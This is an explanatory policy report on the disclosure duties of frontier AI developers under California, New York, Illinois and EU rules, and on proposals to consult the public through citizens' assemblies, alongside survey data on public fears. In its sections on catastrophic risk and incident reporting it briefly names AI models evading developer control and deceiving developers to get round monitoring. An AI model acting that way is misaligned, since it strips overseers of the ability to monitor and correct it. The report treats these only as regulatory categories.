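# Public listening and the rules on what frontier AI developers must disclose

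## What must frontier developers disclose, and what counts as consulting the public?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions about virology or carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted rules that require these companies to publish or report information about the severe risks of their models. Some scholars and campaigners also want the companies to explain the risks to the people who might suffer from them, ask what those people fear, and disclose what those people need to know. Whether that would add anything depends on what the rules already require and on what "consulting the public" means, which can range from a web form to a binding vote.

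### Who the state laws cover

California acted first, when its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first of the three to require independent audits.

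The three laws share most of their wording. SB 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Each state's law applies if people in that state can use the model, wherever the developer is based.

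The risk that the laws care about is also narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
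- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Slow or scattered harm, such as job loss, is not covered, however large.

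### What the public can read

All three laws require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) on its website. California's SB 53 lists ten matters the framework must describe. The central ones are the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it heavily in-house. The list also includes outside assessment, security against theft of the model, incident response, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters, while SB 53 requires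 a developer to describe how it "approaches" them.

All of the laws let the company choose its own thresholds. The company writes them down and is liable if it breaks its own framework. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and give a justification.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of such a document. It covered three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each had a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reached High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. An internal group reviewed the test results and advised the company's leadership. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the threshold the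 states later set. The framework did not estimate how likely any of this was. A regulator, an evaluator or a rival laboratory could use it to check whether the company kept its commitments, but a member of the public would learn little from it about what a model might do to her town.

The other public document is the transparency report, due by the day a new or substantially modified model comes out. Every frontier developer must state the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and the general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Most companies already publish something like this as a "system card", a technical account of a model's testing, and the laws accept that format. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. Its legislators sensibly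 wanted people to be able to verify claims about a model, but a machine-readable format is more useful to analysts with software than to residents.

The California and New York laws both open with legislative findings that public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier AI. But developers can meet their disclosure duties by publishing the information on a website, and they do not have to write it in plain language or deliver it to anyone in particular.

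### What only the state sees

Frontier developers give the most newsworthy information, their reports of "critical safety incidents", to state officials in confidence. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering the incident, while New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it results in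 death or injury.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which may include models the public has never heard of. They must do this every three months unless they settle on another schedule. Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. California's legislators explained in the statute that such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public gets an annual report in which officials aggregate the incidents and remove the names. California's is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

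Developers may redact parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor sees the unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law's framework and disclosure provisions, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or to whom.

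### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its computing threshold ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk", and the European Commission can add others to this class. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. It covers actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties.

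Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the AI Office a framework much like the American ones and a report on each model. The company publishes summarised versions only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The only document that the Act always requires providers to publish is a summary of the content used to train the model.

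The American laws require publication but allow redaction, while the European rules require a confidential file but allow some publication. The Code lists surveys, community consultations and other participatory research among the ways a company may gather information about a risk. The list also includes web searches and literature reviews, and a company can comply without using any of the participatory methods.

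| Rules | Who is covered | What the public reads | What goes to the regulator in confidence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; transparency report for each model | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million per violation |
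| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same thresholds | Same documents; list of large developers that have filed with the state | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Same thresholds | Same documents; redacted audit report | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Training-content summary; shortened framework and model report where necessary | Full framework and model report; incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

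In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's law rules out private lawsuits over violations, and Illinois's law creates no right to bring them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. A resident who thinks a company has hidden a risk can complain but cannot sue the company under these statutes.

### Could federal law displace the state laws?

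As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state AI laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still describes states as legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. The Trump administration has tried other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement followed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

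Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws cover. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead allow state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not been released when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on the proposal at the end of November. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call the shape of their AI policy unclear.

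SB 53 also preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city therefore probably could not require these developers to consult the public on that subject.

### From informing to sharing power

Everything so far concerns information flowing out of companies. The standard tool for sorting the ways people might influence a decision is a ladder published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban renewal. Her article, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranks eight practices by how much power they give ordinary people.

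The bottom rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials use a committee or a meeting to win people over or to treat their discontent as the problem. Arnstein did not count these as participation. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism and which include attitude surveys and public hearings. People hear and are heard, or get a few seats on a board that can outvote them, but nothing guarantees that their views will influence decisions. Only the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) transfer any power to decide.

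Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification and that real cases might need 150 rungs. Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum made a more serious criticism in 2006, writing about health care. They argued that the ladder ranks more control as better in every case and so leaves out what people can contribute by other means. It's far from obvious that a popular vote should decide how much of a frontier AI developer's biological-weapons evaluation to publish, but someone who doubts that it should can still think the developer should ask people what they need to know.

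The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body for people who run such exercises, uses a gentler scale of five steps. Each step carries a promise from the decision-maker:

- **Inform:** we will keep you informed.
- **Consult:** we will also listen, acknowledge your concerns, and tell you how your input influenced the decision.
- **Involve:** we will work with you so that the options themselves reflect your concerns.
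- **Collaborate:** we will seek your advice on solutions and follow it as far as possible.
- **Empower:** we will carry out what you decide.

The association expects more of consultation than Arnstein does, because its promise includes telling the public what happened to their input. Many exercises called consultations do not do this. A government that invites comments and publishes a final rule without explaining what it did with them has consulted in Arnstein's sense but has broken the association's promise.

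By either measure, the state laws mostly provide for informing the public rather than consulting it. SB 53 does allow some limited public input. A transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, but the statute does not require anyone to reply. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, taking account of stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The general public is not named in that list, though the wording does not exclude them.

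### How an assembly works

Deliberation means that people receive information, hear opposing arguments and discuss the question before they give a view. It is separate from how much power they have. A referendum can be binding without any deliberation, and a group that deliberates can have no power beyond the right to publish advice.

The best-known deliberative body is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery. Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, and most recipients don't reply. The organisers then hold a second draw among the volunteers, using quotas so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019, and it met in 2020. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, about 1,750 people replied, and 108 became members.

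The quotas work by giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 600 of them have degrees, compared with 40% of the population. The organisers give 40 seats to graduates and 60 to everyone else. Each graduate then has a chance of 40 in 600, about 7%, and each non-graduate a chance of 60 in 400, or 15%. This corrects for education but not for traits that nobody measured, and people who give up several weekends to discuss policy probably differ from their neighbours in interest, spare time and trust in officials. Climate Assembly UK dealt with the most obvious of these differences by adding a quota for how worried people were about climate change. An assembly on AI would need a similar quota, or it would risk having too many members who are already enthusiastic or alarmed about AI.

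Assembly members normally receive payment and expenses so that poorer people can afford to come. Over several days or weekends, they hear from and question specialists and advocates on different sides, and discuss the matter in small groups with trained facilitators. Then they draft recommendations and vote. The report goes to whoever commissioned the assembly, and what happens next depends on what that body promised at the start. The outcome also depends heavily on who picks the speakers and frames the question, so careful organisers give those jobs to an advisory group with opposing views.

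### Which public?

Users are the easiest people for a company to consult, because it can put a question on their screens. But they have already decided that the product is worth using, and they may care most about its everyday behaviour. The general public also includes people who avoid AI or have never thought about it, and a representative sample gives each of them equal weight. An affected public is a group whose lives the technology changes whether or not they use it, such as translators whose clients have switched to a chatbot or families living beside a new data centre. A national sample of 1,000 may contain two or three translators, too few to draw conclusions from, so an organiser who wants their views has to seek them out.

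These distinctions partly disappear for catastrophic risks. An engineered pandemic would spread beyond a company's customers and beyond New York, so the affected public includes almost everyone, even the billions of people who can't vote in any place that has such a law. Some groups would still be more directly affected, such as hospital staff in a pandemic or power grid operators during a cyberattack, and they would need different information from everyone else.

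The proposal for public listening has three steps. Developers would tell people about the risks in terms they can use, which goes beyond posting a framework online. The company, a regulator or an independent body would systematically gather people's fears and questions. What people said would then help determine what developers must disclose. Existing law covers part of the first step but almost none of the second. At least one law leaves room for the third. The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may write rules under the law. The office may consider additional publication requirements where it finds that they would help safety and transparency.

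## What would a duty to listen require, and who proposes it?

A duty to listen would make the steps of the public-listening proposal compulsory. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has crossed the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons. The state laws require a transparency report by the day of release. A duty to listen would also require the company to explain the danger to, say, hospital staff, ask what they fear and what they would need to know in an outbreak, and publish a reply. The law would have to specify whom the company must ask, whether it must ask them before the release, and who can penalise a company that doesn't ask.

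None of the proposals below would require developers to do all of this. They come from essays, white papers and campaign documents, and none has legislative text. Most would have someone other than the developer ask the public about broader issues than disclosure, such as how fast AI should advance or what values a model should have.

### Duties on the companies themselves

The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, comes closest to proposing that developers have a duty to listen. Its *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) argues that companies should share power with the people whose lives AI materially affects, often without their knowledge or consent, and treat them as "rights-holders". This group includes people living near data centres, workers in data supply chains, users, and populations exposed to wider risks. For data centres, IHRB recommends community benefit agreements,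 which are enforceable contracts on matters such as environmental protection and local jobs. For frontier models, it wants risk disclosure before deployment, independent audits, and oversight that goes beyond self-regulation. But it doesn't say who should receive the risk disclosures or how they could respond, so people living near a data centre would have a much clearer role than people a model might endanger.

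IHRB also points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, companies should consult groups whose rights their business might harm, and report on serious risks in a form the intended audience can use. This is very nearly a duty to listen, but the principles are not binding law, and a company can claim to follow them after talking to a few advocacy groups.

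Alice Siu, associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, has helped run public forums for Meta and other companies. Siu (2025) writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and that the public's voice should be a systematic part of technology governance. But she asks companies to lead and policymakers to create frameworks that "incentivize" deliberation, which would leave a company free to decline.

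### An assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want ordinary people to help decide how fast frontier AI advances. Their proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. It followed a public exchange in September 2026 in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing.

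Landemore and Tang explain the need for it with the stag hunt, a model from game theory. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. Landemore and Tang think that AI companies and the governments in Washington and Beijing are in this position. All of them would do better under a shared slowdown, but they race because they don't trust each other.

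Suppose, as an illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A rival who thinks the other will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above three quarters. The rivals can therefore cooperate without being forced to, but each must be fairly confident that the other will slow down.

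Landemore and Tang say that such confidence requires verification and a witness all parties believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has limited reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. The assembly's independence therefore matters a great deal to the proposal, because its influence would come from reassuring rivals rather than coercing them.

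The weak point is the assumption about what the players want. If one government values winning at 5, it will race even when it is certain the other will slow down, and no witness can change that. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning" (SI is superintelligence). That official seems to want more than reassurance. People chosen by lottery may be impartial, but they can't inspect a model themselves, so they would need to see much of what the state laws currently let developers keep confidential.

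*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by Landemore, proposes asking people all over the world what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. If there were a few years to spare, she would start with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible and end with a global assembly, an idea that goes back to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). She fears that there isn't time, so she would begin with the AI companies' chatbots. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each report around a billion monthly users for these chatbots, and could put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people in one week.

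AI models would turn the answers into a draft "global constitution for AI" within months, and could show where regions disagree. Participants in a live online deliberation, facilitated by AI systems, would then test and correct the draft. In the last and slowest stage, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore suggests that the UN convene this stage so that the companies do not control a process they began.

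She acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that frontier models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 surveyed countries, and that the models cover a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world. She also accepts that it would be hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into a few principles. Her defence is that many constitutions now accepted as legitimate at first excluded women, and later generations corrected them. This isn't very reassuring, since the correction often took more than a century. If the question were what developers should disclose, a developer's own model would be summarising complaints about the developer.

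The finished document would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and violators would damage their reputations. Landemore adds that those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential chip supplies. Someone would have to impose those penalties, though, and the US government, which has the most leverage over chips, is one of the parties the document is supposed to restrain.

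### Choosing a model's values

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, proposes a plan that depends much less on goodwill. Anthropic and other developers write "constitutions", documents setting out the values and directives that guide a model's training. Under the plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions, and a company would have to adopt one of them to sell a model to the federal government.

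Council members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select constitutions from those submitted by developers, research organisations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would analyse the submissions and evaluate how models trained under each constitution perform. If AI capabilities outgrew a constitution within the two years, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

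Companies would have no legal duty to comply. A company could give up federal contracts, or train the model it sells to the government on an approved constitution and its other models on something else. Frazier expects that few would give up so much money and that other large customers would come to prefer the approved standard too. The first seems likely, but the second depends on whether customers such as banks and hospitals care which constitution a model follows, and Frazier offers no evidence that they do.

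The council would also be deciding how models should behave, and a constitution contains little about risk. It describes what a model should do, but not how often the model does something else or what someone could do by misusing it. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile the briefing materials, so developers could influence both what the members learn and the list they choose from.

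Kris Rose, a visiting fellow at Georgetown who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, offers a looser principle. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that the public should define values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. Governments and companies would convene the public through citizens' assemblies or online platforms designed to find agreement in large groups. The public's concerns would inform legislation and help lawmakers decide which problems to take up first, but Rose does not propose making them binding. He mentions a council like Frazier's as a possible later step from public input to oversight.

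Rose's division of labour is hard to apply to disclosure. Deciding how much to publish about a biological-weapons test is partly technical, since some details would help an attacker, but it also involves judging how much risk people will accept in return for knowing more. Rose would leave issues "beyond public view", such as national security, to experts. Much of what the state laws call catastrophic risk would count as national security, so the public would have no say in how much of it stays hidden.

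*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a better division of work. Assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should bear and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. Officials have to act in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits for them in advance. For disclosure, an assembly might decide what the public must be told within a day of a serious incident, and engineers would work out what went wrong.

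### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring public deliberation into international meetings on AI. It lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly among its supporters. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat. The campaign focuses mainly on the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

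The campaign would start with many small assemblies, organised by communities themselves, on questions that the Dialogue identifies. The results would reach diplomats through "docking points", such as a slot on the main agenda or a chance to shape the agenda beforehand. A transnational assembly would come later. In the campaign's submission to the UN, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tim Davies (2026) says these discussions are missing young and old people, indigenous communities, data-labelling workers, and people who are not online but whose jobs, schools or health care AI already affects. He wants organisers to work through local community groups because many of these people will never answer an online consultation.

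Davies also asks for a standing mechanism to track how public input shaped the discussions and report back to the people who gave it. This is the clearest duty to respond in any of these proposals, though it would fall on the organisers of a UN meeting. He wants affected communities to help check whether promises made at the meeting are kept, which could eventually include promises by developers. Governments would not have to follow the public's advice. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper Davies wrote with three colleagues, relies instead on social licence (the public's informal acceptance of an industry), community audits and "hard civic power".

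The first Dialogue gave the campaign only modest encouragement. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil-society alliance. CADE lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the summary's recurring themes, but that phrase can describe a meeting of companies and charities with no ordinary citizens. The Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* describes a separate gathering in Geneva, where participants worked on the design of the Citizens' Track and concluded that international AI forums had not yet shown how anyone's input shaped the outcome. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the campaign also hopes for a place at the AI summit in Geneva that year.

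### Telling the public without asking it

Many people who want more disclosure see no need to consult anyone about it. In October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about the bill wrote a joint plan. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) sets out their four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

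- A developer would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. A government body could make the announcement without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its "safety cases", the arguments for why its models will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive parts redacted.
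- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection.

The 2024 plan's measure on new capabilities goes further than the state laws passed since, which tie publication to a model's release. Under the plan, the public would learn of a dangerous capability before the model was released. People could also comment on the safety cases, but nobody would have to reply, and the company would still decide what counted as a major capability.

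The two writers put information first on democratic grounds. They argue that the public cannot deliberate if people have no idea what the companies are building. They are right that someone who has never heard of a model deceiving its developer is unlikely to ask for reports about it. But a public that learns about AI only from the companies' documents will mostly discuss risks that the companies have already thought of. A duty to listen would therefore have to start with some disclosure and revise what is disclosed after hearing the public's response.

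### Why listen at all?

The most ambitious argument is about legitimacy. It rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. IHRB relies on a similar principle when it calls those people rights-holders. Austin writes that nobody elected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to decide that the world should accept some bad outcomes for the sake of AI's benefits. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Those figures show that people want rules, but not whether they want to help write them. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals.

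The all-affected principle, taken literally, would give too many people a say. A new bakery affects the bakery across the road, but few people think the existing bakery's owner should get a vote on whether the new one opens. The principle is more convincing when a decision imposes a serious risk on people who can't avoid it, and catastrophic risk from AI fits that description well. But no Californian consultation could include everyone exposed to such a risk. It's also unclear whether everyone should have an equal say or whether people who stand to lose more should have more.

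If people are owed a say, a survey is not enough. They would be owed some influence over the result, even if they had nothing new to contribute. The argument also directly supports disclosure, because people can't have a say over a risk that nobody has told them about, but it gives much less guidance on which facts to publish.

The argument from knowledge is more modest, and I'd expect a sceptical regulator to find it easier to accept.

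Siu argues that diverse groups raise insights and questions that a company's internal teams miss when they work in isolation. Davies gives an example from England, where the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI in 2025. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and they stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies says the discussions led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. His organisation worked on the project, so an independent account would be stronger evidence, but the example is plausible because students know things about classrooms that officials don't.

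For frontier AI, the most useful thing the public knows is probably what information it needs. A nurse knows better than a model evaluator what an emergency department must hear on the first day of an outbreak, even though she can't say whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. This would justify asking particular groups about particular documents, without a representative sample or a vote, and a company could stop asking once the answers became repetitive. People can misjudge how likely a disaster is and still know what they would need to be told.

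Rose's argument for listening is based on trust. He says people accept rules, and perhaps the technology too, when they have helped shape those rules. His main example is Taiwan, where he says trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, and he credits Tang's digital tools and changes in values and communication. But Taiwan also elected a new governing party in 2016 and kept COVID-19 largely under control in 2020, and either could have raised trust a lot. Rose also cites decades of research linking citizens' assemblies to greater trust in government, which is better support than one country's before-and-after figures.

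Trust is a risky goal for a company to pursue directly, because anything that calms people down would serve it, including a well-produced forum that changes nothing. People who come to trust a bad rule are worse off than before. A forum like this can also fail to win trust. IHRB reports that communities near data centres often say companies consulted them but did not hear them. So even if trust is the goal, a developer would have to show people what it changed, or explain why it changed nothing.

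### Don't elected legislatures already do this?

One objection to all of this is that the public has already been heard through elections. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elected the legislators who wrote the frontier laws and can remove them if they dislike the result, but they can't vote out members of a council chosen by lottery. Legislators also have to weigh AI against schools, taxes and everything else, while an assembly on a single subject can recommend expensive rules without having to fund them.

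*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the related criticism that much prominent research on AI and democracy concentrates on lotteries and deliberation. It recommends studying enduring democratic publics instead. This matters for the proposals above because an assembly disbands after a few months, while a union or a party can keep pressing a company for years.

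Frazier replies that Congress is too slow and too unpopular for the task. He points out that it has passed no legislation in response to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that much of the population would reflexively challenge whatever it decided about a model's values. Landemore also doubts that any government is moving fast enough or has the standing to act alone. In a conversation on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026), the two discuss why these decisions should not rest solely with elected officials, technical experts and the companies. Austin adds that recent federal policy has largely bypassed Congress. Her main example is the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which no legislature voted on.

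Congress's unpopularity is a weak reason to prefer a council, because people might distrust the council too. A survey that Rose cites found that Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or industry to set guardrails for AI, and people chosen by lottery are not experts. Assemblies are not obviously faster than legislatures either, since three states passed frontier AI laws within about a year.

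A better reply is that the legislatures left the thresholds and the wording of safety frameworks to the companies, and no legislator voted on what a hospital or a town should be told. Elections are a poor way to settle such details because voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once. A duty to listen could cover these decisions while leaving the legislature in charge, because the legislature would have to enact it. Congress has long imposed a similar duty on federal agencies, which must generally invite public comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones before making it final.

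## What do people fear from AI, and do disclosure rules cover it?

Surveys suggest that Americans worry most about losing jobs, losing the ability to think for themselves, and misinformation, while the state laws deal with mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes by AI models, and loss of control. This difference matters because a duty to listen would add little if people mostly feared the things that developers already have to disclose.

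### The Anthropic Public Record

Anthropic, a frontier developer, commissioned the largest survey of these fears, the Anthropic Public Record (2026). YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, taking a separate sample in each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The answers were then weighted to match the population on state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The large sample keeps the national sampling error to 0.6 percentage points either way, but it can't correct for the wording of a question or for the fact that all respondents had chosen to join an online panel.

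Among respondents, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (relying on AI until people can't think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. These were the only harms out of 20 that worried a majority, though at least a quarter of respondents had some concern about each of the others. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common fears, and more people cited terrorism than AI "going rogue". Job loss was the top concern in every state, from 71% in Iowa to 57% in Mississippi, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%).

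The survey's wording and scoring affected these numbers. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted the top four ratings as "worried", so someone who was only somewhat worried counted as much as someone who was terrified. If 64 people in 100 were mildly worried about jobs and 40 were terrified of an engineered pandemic, job loss would rank first. Asking about personal concern may also have favoured jobs over terrorism, because people can think an attack would be dreadful without expecting to be caught in one.

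About a fifth of the people who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about it. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly about the future. That seems right, but the fear can still be reasonable. A parent who never uses chatbots would lose nothing if they vanished, but she could still worry about their effect on her son's homework.

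Among people who use AI every day at work, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who feel secure in their jobs may be quicker to take it up, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Worry also rose with education, and was nearly 10 percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

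Nearly half of respondents (48%) put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. But only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, 44% chose safety over growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.

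Anthropic has an interest in these answers. It wrote about them alongside its own policy proposals, which include mandatory safety testing and transparency requirements, and it chose the harms on the list. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate how few people trust companies like it. The bigger limitation for this report is that the published results don't cover what people want developers to tell them.

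### What independent surveys add

Other pollsters also find widespread fear about jobs, but it isn't always the top fear. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a stricter measure, counting only people who were "extremely" or "very" concerned. It found that 56% of American adults were that concerned about job loss and 66% about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried that someone would use it to stir up political chaos. So the order of the top fears in the Anthropic survey depends partly on its scale and the fears it listed, but jobs and misinformation rank near the top regardless.

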